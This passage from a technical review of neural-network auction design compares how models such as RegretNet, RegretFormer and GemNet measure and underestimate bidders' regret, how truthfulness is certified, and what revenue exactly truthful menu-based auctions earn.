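In the experiments described so far, the researchers chose the distribution, usually uniform, and could draw as many valuation profiles from it as they liked. The results show that training can find a good auction when data are unlimited, but not that a seller could do the same with data from past sales.

A seller running one auction a day would need about 1,750 years to collect 640,000 profiles. That is a small number for a large ad exchange, but its records contain bids rather than valuations. RegretNet has worked well in small settings with about 5,000 profiles, so the usual 640,000 may be far more than those settings need. A seller with less data could fit a distribution to it and draw training profiles from that distribution, but any errors in the fit would then affect the auction.

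Pooling auctions of different sizes is another way to get more from limited data. Ivanov and colleagues trained each network on a mixture of auctions with two or three bidders and three to seven items. RegretFormer earned average revenue of 2.703, compared with 2.573 for RegretNet, at similar regret (0.0039 and 0.0035). The auctions were simulated, with uniformly distributed values.

Recent studies often keep the same set-up, drawing simulated profiles from a given distribution. Okada used 640,000 of them. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) also draws its profiles this way, and trains RegretNet to sell one item to bidders whose values are correlated, with a regret limit of 0.0001.

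*Learn then Decide* (2025) compares several ways of learning an auction, including in markets with only 10 or 50 bids. It uses real bids from the US government's AWS-3 auction of radio spectrum licences. MyersonNet, a neural network that Dütting and colleagues designed for selling a single item, did worst, behind even the empirical Myerson auction. This suggests that neural networks can do worse than much simpler methods when there are few bids. The paper measures performance by "regret", which here seems to mean lost revenue, since MyersonNet and the empirical Myerson auction are both truthful by design. The comparison therefore doesn't test RegretNet's way of limiting regret.

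## Is the reported regret the true regret?

Papers on trained auctions often understate regret, sometimes by a factor of hundreds. Regret is the gain from a bidder's best lie, so a search that misses that lie underestimates regret. Checking every lie is practical only for a few items. With 1,000 possible reports per item, a bidder has a million combinations for two items and 10^30 for ten. Researchers therefore use gradient ascent, which improves a lie step by step.

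For example, suppose an auction sells an item for 0.6 to a buyer who reports at least 0.6. Because of a flaw, it also sells the item for 0.1 to anyone who reports between 0.30 and 0.31. A buyer with a value of 0.8 could gain 0.5 from this flaw. But almost everywhere, a small change in the report doesn't change the buyer's utility, so the gradient is zero and gradient ascent stays where it started. A random starting point has a 1% chance of landing on the flaw, so 1,000 random starts would almost certainly find it. If the flaw required reports in a narrow range for two items at once, 1,000 starts would find it less than 10% of the time. Trained networks are smoother than this, but they can still have narrow peaks.

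### Four models, four searches

*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compares the searches used to measure regret for four models. The length of each step is the slope times the learning rate, which is given in the last column.

| Model | Random starts | Steps per start | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.1 |
| ALGnet | 300 | 300 | 0.001 |
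| RegretFormer | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| CITransNet | 100 | 200 | 0.001 |

ALGnet's search can't go far from where it starts. If the slope is never more than 1, 300 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 change a report by at most 0.3. RegretFormer's search can go much further, but it starts from only one point, and its longer steps can jump over a narrow peak.

To see how much the search affects the measured regret, You and colleagues used the official code for three of the models to train them on auctions with three bidders and ten items, then measured each auction's regret with all three searches.

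| Trained auction | RegretNet's search | ALGnet's search | RegretFormer's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.00162 | 0.00040 | 0.00155 |
| ALGnet | 0.00478 | 0.00156 | 0.00389 |
| RegretFormer | 0.01059 | 0.14402 | 0.00517 |

Each row describes a single auction, so differences within a row come only from the search. ALGnet's search finds the least regret in the first two auctions but the most in RegretFormer's, 28 times as much as RegretFormer's own search. You et al. attribute this to the smaller learning rate. None of the three searches finds the most regret in every auction, so adopting one as a standard wouldn't solve the problem.

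For ALGnet, the search underestimated regret mainly because it ran for too few steps. With 300 starts, the measured regret was 0.00014 after 100 steps, 0.00156 after 300 steps and 0.00463 after 1,000 steps, and barely changed after that. In a 2,000-step search, raising the number of starts from 300 to 1,000 increased the measured regret by only about 2%.

### A minimum from lies about one item

A simple check can show that a regret figure is too low without finding the bidder's best lie. It changes the bidder's report for one item at a time, trying every grid value while the other reports stay truthful, and records the largest gain across all items. A bidder can lie about just one item, so the true regret is at least this large. With ten items and 1,000 grid values, the check takes 10,000 reports per bidder and valuation profile, instead of the 10^30 needed to try every combination.

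For ALGnet with three bidders and ten items, this minimum averages 0.00217 over the test profiles. ALGnet's own search found a regret of 0.00156, which must therefore be too low. The search missed lies that a bidder could find by changing a single number.

A regret figure that passes a check of lies about one item at a time may still be too low, because the best lie may involve several items. Suppose an auction gives a discount of 0.5 only to bidders who report values below 0.2 for each of two items. A bidder who values each item at 0.8 gains nothing by lying about only one, but could gain up to 0.5 by lying about both.

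You and colleagues also compute item-wise regret, the sum of the gains from the best lie about each item. This sum is at most m times the true regret, but it can be zero when the true regret is not, as in the discount example. It is a better estimate when the items interact little. For ALGnet with two bidders and two items, the single-item minimum was 0.00059, the true regret on the grid was 0.00072, and the item-wise sum was 0.00077.

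### Better starting points

The best lies about single items are also good places to start a wider search. You and colleagues run gradient ascent from

- the report that combines the best lie for every item,
- each single-item lie on its own, with the other reports truthful, and
- if needed, some random reports and some random variations on the combined lie and on the truth.

With ten items, the first two groups give 11 starting points, which were enough for RegretNet and ALGnet. RegretFormer needed 240 more from the third group. The table compares each model's own search with this guided search.

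| Trained auction | Bidders × items | Own search | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 3 × 10 | 0.00162 | 0.00162 |
| ALGnet | 3 × 10 | 0.00156 | 0.00473 |
| RegretFormer, 0.1% budget | 3 × 10 | 0.00517 | 0.36580 |
| RegretFormer, 0.1% budget | 2 × 5 | 0.00154 | 0.04255 |
| RegretFormer, 0.01% budget | 2 × 2 | 0.00004 | 0.01831 |
| CITransNet | 3 × 10 | 0.00024 | 0.00482 |

RegretNet's figure didn't change, which suggests that its expensive search was good enough here. With five bidders and ten items, the guided search raised it slightly, from 0.00472 to 0.00525. ALGnet's true regret was about three times what its own search found, and CITransNet's was 20 times. (The CITransNet auction used a different distribution of values, so its regret isn't directly comparable with the others.)

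With two bidders and two items, RegretFormer's regret was more than 400 times as high as its own search had found. The bidders could together gain about 4% of revenue by misreporting their valuations, although the designer had set a limit of 0.01%. With three bidders and ten items, regret was about 70 times as high as the search had found. The problem was much smaller with only one bidder, where regret under the same limit was 0.00021, compared with the 0.00009 that the search had found.

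The guided search is also fast. For ALGnet with five bidders and ten items, it found a regret of 0.00525 in 1.19 hours, while a search with 1,000 random starts and 2,000 steps found 0.00524 in 216.9 hours. With five bidders and two items, You and colleagues could also check the guided search against an exhaustive search of the grid. The guided search found 0.00038 in 0.15 hours, and the exhaustive search found 0.00039 in 86 hours.

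These tests against known answers cover only ALGnet with two items. For larger auctions, the new figures are lower bounds, because the search may have missed a more profitable lie. This matters most for RegretFormer, where successively stronger searches found regrets of 0.005, 0.144 and then 0.366. There is no evidence that 0.366 is close to the maximum.

### Why earlier checks missed it

Ivanov and colleagues tested in two ways whether RegretFormer's higher revenue came from a poor search for lies. First, they tried the best lies they had found against one network on another. Second, they trained a different network to imitate RegretFormer and searched for lies against the imitation. The first test revealed underestimated regret in EquivariantNet, another auction network, when they trained it on auctions of several sizes. They found no problem with RegretFormer in either test.

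Both tests used similar gradient searches, so both could have missed the same type of lie. A result with three bidders and ten items may have been a warning of this. A RegretNet trained to imitate RegretFormer had a regret of 0.027, about ten times what bidders gained from the same lies against RegretFormer itself. Ivanov and colleagues suggested that RegretNet was stuck in a poor solution or couldn't represent the better auction.

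It is also unclear how closely the re-tested network matches the published one. You et al. measured a regret of 0.00517 using RegretFormer's own search settings, whereas Ivanov et al. had published 0.00179.

Training can make underestimation worse. It rewards revenue and penalizes only the gains from lying that the search finds, so a network can raise its score by moving towards auctions whose profitable lies are hard to find. An and Du warn that a stronger search doesn't fully remove this risk, because the network can overfit to the kind of lie the search looks for.

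### Comparing revenue between low-regret auctions

The ranking of two auctions can reverse when regret is estimated with a different search for profitable misreports. The table shows the revenue guaranteed after converting the three auctions with three bidders and ten items to exact (Bayesian) truthfulness, calculated with the square-root formula. The calculation assumes that the regret figures are averages per bidder.

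| Auction | Revenue if bidders are truthful | Guarantee, own search | Guarantee, guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 5.54 | 5.22 | 5.22 |
| ALGnet | 5.55 | 5.23 | 5.00 |
| RegretFormer | 6.18 | 5.58 | 2.07 |

RegretFormer is clearly the best of the three models when judged by each model's own search, and it is the only one guaranteed to earn more than the 5.31 from selling the items separately. It is clearly the worst under the guided search, where none of the three is guaranteed to beat separate sales. These guarantees are minimums, so a converted auction may earn more. But RegretFormer's lead of 0.64 over RegretNet is smaller than the total of 1.1 that RegretFormer's three bidders could gain by lying.

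Higher revenue at the same reported regret is therefore weak evidence of a better auction unless the same strong search measured both auctions' regret. Sometimes revenue alone proves that an auction isn't truthful. With two bidders and two items, RegretFormer's revenue under the looser budget was 0.902, above the upper bound of 0.892 that *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (2026) certifies for truthful auctions.

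### Proving that no better lie exists

A search for profitable lies gives only a lower bound on regret, because it may miss the best one. An upper bound requires proof that no lie would gain the bidder more than that amount. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) uses integer programming to prove such bounds.

The method works on networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which units are on and which are off, the network is a linear function of the reports, and finding the best lie is easy. The integer program has a yes-or-no variable for whether each unit is on. The solver rules out large groups of on-off combinations at a time by proving that no lie that produces them can beat the best one found so far. Once it has ruled out every combination, the best lie found is optimal.

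RegretNet's design doesn't fit this method, so Curry and colleagues changed it in three ways:

- They replaced the softmax function, which is curved, with sparsemax, which is made of linear pieces. It turns scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 into probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0%.
- RegretNet's payment rule multiplies variables together, which is hard for the solver, so in some networks they let the payment be any number and penalized overcharging during training. About 5% of profiles still had an overcharge, but it was never more than 0.01.
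- They trained the units to stay always on or always off where possible, which leaves fewer combinations to rule out.

With two bidders and two items, one of these networks had an average regret of 0.008 according to a 1,000-step gradient search and 0.013 according to the certificates. Across all of Curry and colleagues' tests with one or two bidders and two items, the search found 53% to 84% of the certified regret. They used different random profiles for the two measurements, so part of the gap could be due to chance. The networks also had higher regret than the original RegretNet, and Curry and colleagues couldn't tell whether the new design or the training was the cause.

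Each certificate covers one bidder at one valuation profile, so the seller still has to estimate average regret from a sample of profiles, with the usual sampling error. On a desktop processor, a certificate took about 6 seconds with two bidders and two items, and 72 seconds with three bidders and three items. At the slower rate, certifying all three bidders at 10,000 profiles would take about 25 days. Adding items slows the solver more than adding bidders does, because only one bidder's reports vary. Nobody has reported such certificates for the auctions with ten items, where the gap between reported and true regret was largest.

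For single-item auctions, certification can cover every profile at once. A deterministic single-item auction with threshold payments is truthful as long as raising a winning bid never makes it lose. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* uses integer programs to search for any profile where a winner would lose by bidding more. Five bidders require 25 programs, because for each of the five possible winners, the item could instead go to one of four rivals or stay unsold. If none of the programs finds such a profile, regret is exactly zero everywhere.

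The method needs very small networks. With five bidders, a version of RegretNet with two hidden layers of 50 units took 21 to 100 minutes to verify. The test also depends on each bidder having a single value, so it doesn't extend to bidders with separate values for several items.

### Looking inside a trained auction

Another way to check a trained auction is to find which parts of the network affect bidders' incentives. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* for a CITransNet with two bidders and five items. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. For each bidder and item, it replaced 64 internal numbers with a combination of at most 32 of 512 features. Running the auction on the rewritten activity changed total payments by only about 0.0005 on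 average.

A language model then described when each feature was active and linked the feature to an economic outcome, such as revenue or the share of a bidder's value that the bidder pays. The descriptions were only moderately accurate. When the same model, in a separate context, used them to predict whether a feature was active in new auctions, 63% of its "active" predictions were correct, compared with about half for guessing.

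Changing the features provides stronger evidence. Kong and colleagues switched off, halved and doubled each of the 512 features, and the linked outcome moved steadily in the expected direction for 165 of them. They then searched again for profitable lies in each altered auction. Strengthening a feature significantly raised regret for 26 of the 165 and lowered it for 17.

The largest increases in regret came from features linked to how much bidders keep of their value. One is active when a bidder wins most of an item and pays little for it. Doubling it raised average regret by 0.033, presumably because it increased the reward for any report that triggers the feature. Kong and colleagues suggest that designers might eventually adjust such features to balance revenue against regret.

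These regret figures also come from a gradient search, with the same 200 steps and learning rate of 0.001 as CITransNet's own. In a similar auction with two bidders and five items, You et al. found that CITransNet's search missed more than four fifths of the regret. A feature that appears to lower regret may therefore only make profitable lies harder for the search to find.

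## Can networks learn exactly truthful auctions without losing revenue?

A designer who uses a network that can produce only truthful auctions doesn't need to search for profitable lies. With one buyer, such networks have found the known optimal auctions. With several bidders, researchers have computed an upper limit on the revenue of any truthful auction in two small cases, and the best of these networks comes within 4% of it in both. For larger auctions, nobody knows how much revenue a designer loses by requiring exact truthfulness.

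### Why menus make an auction truthful

Suppose an auction offers a bidder a menu of options, each with an allocation and a price, and picks the option that is best for the bidder according to their report. If the menu doesn't depend on that report, a lie can only change which option the auction picks. A truthful bidder already gets the best one, so lying can't help. The menu may depend on the other bidders' reports. In a second-price auction, for example, a bidder whose highest rival bids 0.6 can either get the item for 0.6 or get nothing and pay nothing.

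*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) relies on a 1979 theorem by Hammond, which shows that every DSIC auction has this form. A designer who considers only menus therefore loses no revenue.

### Learning a menu for one buyer

RochetNet, which Dütting and colleagues developed alongside RegretNet, learns a menu for one buyer. Training directly adjusts the price of each option and the probability of getting each item. The menu includes a free option of getting nothing, which makes the auction individually rational. The buyer's utility is the highest of several linear functions of their values, so it is convex, as Rochet's theorem requires.

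Gradient methods need revenue to change smoothly, but a buyer's choice jumps from one option to another as prices change. During training, a softmax function replaces the choice with probabilities that are higher for options the buyer prefers. For example, the optimal menu for two items with uniform values prices each item at 0.667 and the pair at 0.862. A buyer with values of 0.8 and 0.3 gets a utility of 0.238 from the pair and 0.133 from the first item alone. Multiplying all the utilities by 5 before applying the softmax gives the pair a probability of 51%, while multiplying them by 100 gives it more than 99.99%. Training starts with a small multiplier and raises it. In the actual sale, the auction picks the buyer's best option, so it is truthful even if training went badly.

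MenuNet (Shen, Tang and Zuo, 2019) also learns a menu for one buyer. Both networks can also serve many buyers of digital content, which the seller can copy freely.

### When two bidders choose the same item

When several bidders choose from separate menus, their combined choices may oversell an item. If the seller fixed this by scaling down everyone's share of the item, your share would depend on what your rivals choose. Their menus depend on your report, so you could gain by lying to steer them away from the item.

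Affine maximisers avoid the problem by choosing a single allocation that covers all bidders, and they are truthful whatever weights and boosts the seller uses. AMenuNet, a network that Duan and colleagues built in 2023, learns the weights, the boosts and a list of candidate allocations, which can include lotteries. The list has 512 entries by default, far fewer than the 59,049 ways to allocate ten items between two bidders.

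But not every truthful auction is an affine maximiser, and the restriction can lead to odd results. Wang and colleagues found that, in an auction with three bidders and three items, a trained AMenuNet sometimes gave a bidder an item they valued at zero.

### How GemNet adjusts its prices

GemNet keeps a separate menu for each bidder. One network sets the allocations on a bidder's menu and another sets the prices, both using only the other bidders' reports. Training raises revenue and penalizes overselling. It doesn't have to search for lies, so with three bidders and two items it takes about 15 minutes. The trained menus still oversell in up to 0.1% or 0.5% of cases, depending on the auction. To prevent this, GemNet adjusts the prices after training:

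1. Fix the other bidders' reports at a point on a grid. This also fixes bidder 1's menu.
2. For each value on the grid that bidder 1 might have, work out what the others would choose and which of bidder 1's options would still be feasible.
3. Find the smallest total price change that makes bidder 1 prefer a feasible option at every one of these values.
4. Repeat this for every combination of the others' reports, and then for the other bidders in turn. (With two bidders, adjusting one bidder's menus is enough.)

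Step 3 is a mixed-integer program with yes-or-no variables that mark which feasible option is best at each value. It always has a solution because the seller can raise prices until the bidder takes nothing.

Suppose two bidders compete for one item, and the networks have learned to charge each bidder 0.025 less than the other's report. If bidder 2 reports 0.60, bidder 1 can buy for 0.575. But bidder 2 also wants the item unless bidder 1 reports more than 0.625, so on a grid with steps of 0.01, bidder 1 must not buy at any value up to 0.62. With a safety margin of 0.02, the program raises bidder 1's price to 0.64. This price doesn't depend on bidder 1's report, so the auction stays truthful.

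GemNet needs the margin because real reports fall between grid points. In a sale, it uses the price changes from the nearest grid point, and the networks' outputs change only slowly with the reports. Wang and colleagues prove that nothing is oversold if each bidder's best option beats all the others by the margin at every grid point. This condition can't quite hold in a useful auction, because a bidder who buys at high values but not at low ones is almost indifferent somewhere in between. The faster version of the method also omits the margin at most grid points. Bidders still can't gain by choosing a different option from their menus, but a seller would be wise to check new profiles for overselling.

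Without shortcuts, the adjustment would be impractical even for two bidders and two items. The table shows the effect of adding each shortcut in turn, with 100 grid values per item. The last column assumes that one computer solves the programs one after another.

| Shortcut added | Programs | Yes-or-no variables in each | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 548,866 | 3.1 years |
| Skip menus that never oversell on the grid | 3,527 | 548,866 | 1.1 years |
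| Keep most of the choices that were already feasible | 3,527 | 38,312 | 26 days |
| Only raise prices, and ignore options already worse than nothing | 3,527 | 373 | 2.9 hours |
| Use a coarser grid where menus change slowly | 3,527 | 28 | 1.1 hours |

The number of programs still grows exponentially with the number of bidders and items, because each combination of the other bidders' values may need its own program.

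### What GemNet earns

The table compares revenue when values are uniform on [0,1]. Bidders are additive, except in the last row, where they are unit-demand. The final column gives the better of the RegretNet and RegretFormer results, with its reported regret in brackets.

| Bidders × items | Separate Myerson auctions | AMenuNet | GemNet | RegretNet or RegretFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 0.833 | 0.863 | 0.878 | 0.908 (0.0005) |
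| 2 × 5 | 2.083 | 2.277 | 2.310 | 2.437 (0.0015) |
| 3 × 3 | 1.592 | 1.632 | 1.675 | 1.681 (0.0018) |
| 3 × 5 | 2.657 | 2.801 | 3.124 | 2.651 (0.0110) |
| 2 × 10, unit-demand | – | 1.291 | 1.429 | 1.432 (0.0049) |

GemNet earns 1% to 3% more than AMenuNet in the first three rows and about 11% more in the last two. The low-regret networks seem to earn up to 5% more than GemNet in four of the five auctions. Some or all of this advantage may come from regret, and their true regret may be higher than the table shows.

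The auction with three bidders and five items is an outlier. The low-regret network earned less there than separate sales did, so it was probably badly trained. GemNet's figure also looks high. With three bidders, its revenue per item rises from 0.56 for three items to 0.62 for five, but with two bidders it rises only from 0.44 for two items to 0.46 for five.

Yao's formula gives the optimal DSIC revenue for two items, each worth one of two possible values, so learned auctions can be tested against it. Suppose two bidders value each item at 3 with probability 0.3 and otherwise at 4. The best DSIC auction earns 7.4774. GemNet earned 7.4735 before the price adjustment and 7.4774 after, compared with 7.0697 for AMenuNet. RegretNet's reported revenue was 7.5017, more than any DSIC auction can earn, with a regret of 0.0055.

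### Menus of bundles

GemNet assumes that bidders are additive or unit-demand, but some items are worth more together. Suppose a left shoe and a right shoe are worth 1 as a pair and nothing alone. A lottery that gives the buyer both shoes half the time and neither otherwise is worth 0.5. If the seller flips a separate coin for each shoe, the buyer still gets each one half the time, but the lottery is worth only 0.25. A menu option therefore has to specify the probability of each bundle, not just of each item, and with 50 items there are about 10^15 bundles.

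Wang, Jiang and Parkes (2025), in *BundleFlow*, solve this for one buyer by letting each option use only a few bundles, eight by default, and learning which ones. Each option has eight starting points in a space with one dimension per item. A network moves each point to a corner of a cube, whose coordinates, all 0 or 1, show which items are in the bundle. Wang and colleagues first train the network to reach the corners, then keep it fixed while they adjust the starting points, their probabilities and the prices to raise revenue. The auction is truthful because, with so few bundles per option, it can calculate the buyer's utility exactly.

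In tests on valuations from CATS, a standard generator of simulated bids, BundleFlow earned 31% to 41% more than the best of four simpler menus when there were 50 items, and 13% to 25% more when there were 150. With ten items, where a menu of 5,000 options can list all 1,024 bundles, BundleFlow earned 3% to 9% less than the best simple menu.

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gain to lotteries. In one test with 50 items, revenue was 590 with two bundles per menu option and 279 with one. But selling all 50 items together at a single price earned 319, and a menu with one bundle per option could have included that offer. Training must have missed it, so the comparison overstates the benefit of lotteries.

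Extending BundleFlow to several bidders would require something like GemNet's price adjustment, with a grid over each bidder's values for every bundle. With ten items, each bidder has 1,023 bundle values.

### A ceiling on truthful revenue

GemNet's revenue is a lower bound on what the best truthful auction can earn. *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* trains a network to find an upper bound, which limits how much more another truthful auction could earn.

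The method starts on a grid of possible valuations. It gives a non-negative weight λ(v′, v) to each condition that a bidder with valuation v′ must not gain by reporting v. In a truthful auction, honesty is at least as good as any lie, so we can add λ times the advantage of honesty to the revenue without lowering it. If the weights balance at every valuation, all the payments cancel. The weights on the lies that a bidder with valuation v could tell, including staying away, must add up to the probability of v plus the weights on other valuations' lies that report v. What remains is a virtual value for each item,

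Φ(v) = v − (1/f(v)) · Σ λ(v′, v) · (v′ − v),

where f(v) is the probability of v, and the sum is over all other valuations v′. Expected revenue can't exceed the average of the highest virtual value for each item, counting negative ones as zero.

For example, suppose one buyer values one item at 1 or 2 with equal probability. If only staying away has positive weight, each virtual value equals the value itself, and the ceiling is 1.5. If we put a weight of 1/2 on the lie of reporting 1 when the value is 2, the virtual value of 1 falls to 1 − 2 · (1/2) · 1 = 0. The ceiling is then 1, equal to the revenue from the best price.

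Any balanced weights give a valid ceiling, and the network searches for the lowest one. For each valuation, it outputs the share of that valuation's total weight that goes to each lie, and a system of linear equations turns these shares into weights that balance exactly. Even a half-trained network therefore gives a valid ceiling, though perhaps a loose one.

For uniform values, a further step extends the upper bound on revenue from the grid to all the values in between. With two bidders and two items, the bound falls from 0.944 with ten grid values per item to 0.892 with 50. With one buyer and two items, the bound is 0.552 with 200 grid values, compared with an optimal revenue of 0.549.

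| Bidders × items | GemNet | Ceiling | RegretNet (regret) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 0.876 | 0.892 | 0.908 (0.001) |
| 3 × 2 | 1.079 | 1.120 | 1.111 (0.002) |

GemNet's revenue is within 1.8% of the ceiling in the first auction and 3.7% in the second. Wang and colleagues also quote a revenue of 0.8979 for GemNet in the first auction, but that is above the ceiling, so a truthful auction could not achieve it.

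No DSIC auction can earn 0.908, so at least 0.016 of that revenue depends on bidders reporting truthfully even when they could gain by misreporting. The figure is probably RegretFormer's, because it matches the revenue Ivanov and colleagues published for that network. With three bidders, RegretNet's revenue is below the ceiling for DSIC auctions, but this doesn't show that a truthful auction could earn as much.

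The ceiling applies only to DSIC auctions, and a BIC auction might earn more. For values that aren't uniformly distributed, the reported limits hold only on the grid, and extending them to continuous values requires a correction that is large unless the grid is very fine.

### Correlated bidders

If bidders' values are correlated, the seller can learn about one bidder from the others' reports. Affine maximisers make limited use of this because, under them, a winner's payment can never fall as a rival's value rises. Suppose two bidders' values for one item always add up to 1. If bidder 2 reports 0.2, the seller knows that bidder 1's value is 0.8 and would like to charge that much. If bidder 2 reports 0.4, the seller would like to charge only 0.6, but an affine maximiser cannot lower the payment as bidder 2's report rises.

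In *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment*, Sun, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a charge to each bidder's payment, and the charge depends only on the other bidders' reports. For example, if bidder 2 reports 0.2 in a second-price auction, bidder 1 would pay 0.2, and the seller adds a charge of 0.6 for a total of 0.8. Bidder 1 can't change the charge by lying, so the auction stays truthful. For some distributions, the best deterministic affine maximiser earns an arbitrarily small share of the optimal revenue, and adding these charges raises its revenue to the optimum.

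The charge can leave a bidder worse off than staying out of the auction. If bidder 1's value were only 0.7, they would gain 0.5 from the second-price auction and then pay the charge of 0.6, for a net loss of 0.1. Sun and colleagues penalize such losses in training, and can remove them afterwards by letting any bidder who would take a loss opt out, with no items and no payment. Each bidder's utility is then the larger of zero and their original utility, so truth-telling is still best.

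They tested this on simulated auctions where each item has a random total value, which the bidders split at random.

| Bidders × items, correlation | AMenuNet | With charges | With charges and opting out | Profiles where a bidder would lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 5, stronger | 1.881 | 2.366 | 2.269 | 3.9% |
| 2 × 5, weaker | 1.736 | 1.944 | 1.893 | 2.4% |
| 5 × 5, stronger | 1.212 | 1.321 | 1.308 | 0.5% |
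| 5 × 5, weaker | 1.024 | 1.041 | 1.033 | 0.8% |

When bidders can opt out, the charges raise revenue by 21% in the first row but by less than 1% in the last. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a single item and independent bidders, the charges do not increase the revenue of the best deterministic affine maximiser.

For single-item auctions, *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* starts from Myerson's rule, which sells to the bidder with the highest virtual value. This rule may not be truthful when bidders' valuations are correlated. If a winning bidder raises their bid, the seller infers something different about the other bidders, so a rival may then have the highest virtual value and win instead. The revenue calculated for this rule is still an upper bound on what a deterministic truthful auction can earn.

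The method trains a very small network to imitate the rule. Because the network can't copy the rule's finer details, which often include the violations, it may be truthful even when the rule isn't. Integer programs then check whether the network is truthful. If they find a violation, the designer can train again from a new random start, penalize the violation in further training, or raise the winner's price until no higher bid would lose. In one set of tests, the resulting auctions earned on average 0.26% less than the upper bound, compared with 2.7% less for a version of RegretNet made truthful in the same way.

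### Samples, and when regret is still practical

With menus and affine maximisers, the seller needs samples only to find an auction with high revenue. The earlier sample bound for lottery menus also covers RochetNet, and the earlier bound for short lists of boosted allocations covers affine maximisers whose list is fixed in advance.

Wang and colleagues leave a sample bound for GemNet to future work. They typically train it for about 20,000 steps on batches of 8,192 profiles, or 164 million profiles if each batch is new. Checking the revenue of a finished auction takes far fewer profiles, and the seller doesn't have to search for lies. With two items worth at most 1 each, about 74,000 fresh profiles are enough to estimate revenue to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality.

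The charges for correlated bidders are an exception, because the seller also needs samples to ensure that bidders don't lose by taking part. For a fixed affine maximiser, Sun and colleagues prove that the gap between the average loss on N samples and the true average loss shrinks at a rate of about 1/√N.

Regret is still the practical choice when no known truthful design fits the bidders' preferences or the constraints on the sale. An and Du recommend building truthfulness into the network when the designer needs it and can accept a more restricted set of auctions. They describe regret penalties as a flexible baseline for auctions with many dimensions. For example, if several bidders have arbitrary values for bundles, a seller who wants exact truthfulness can use an affine maximiser but has no practical way to search all truthful auctions. GemNet can also be impractical for large auctions.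 With five additive bidders and ten items, a size that RegretNet can handle, GemNet would have to adjust each bidder's prices for every combination of 40 rival values, which is about a trillion combinations even with two grid values for each.
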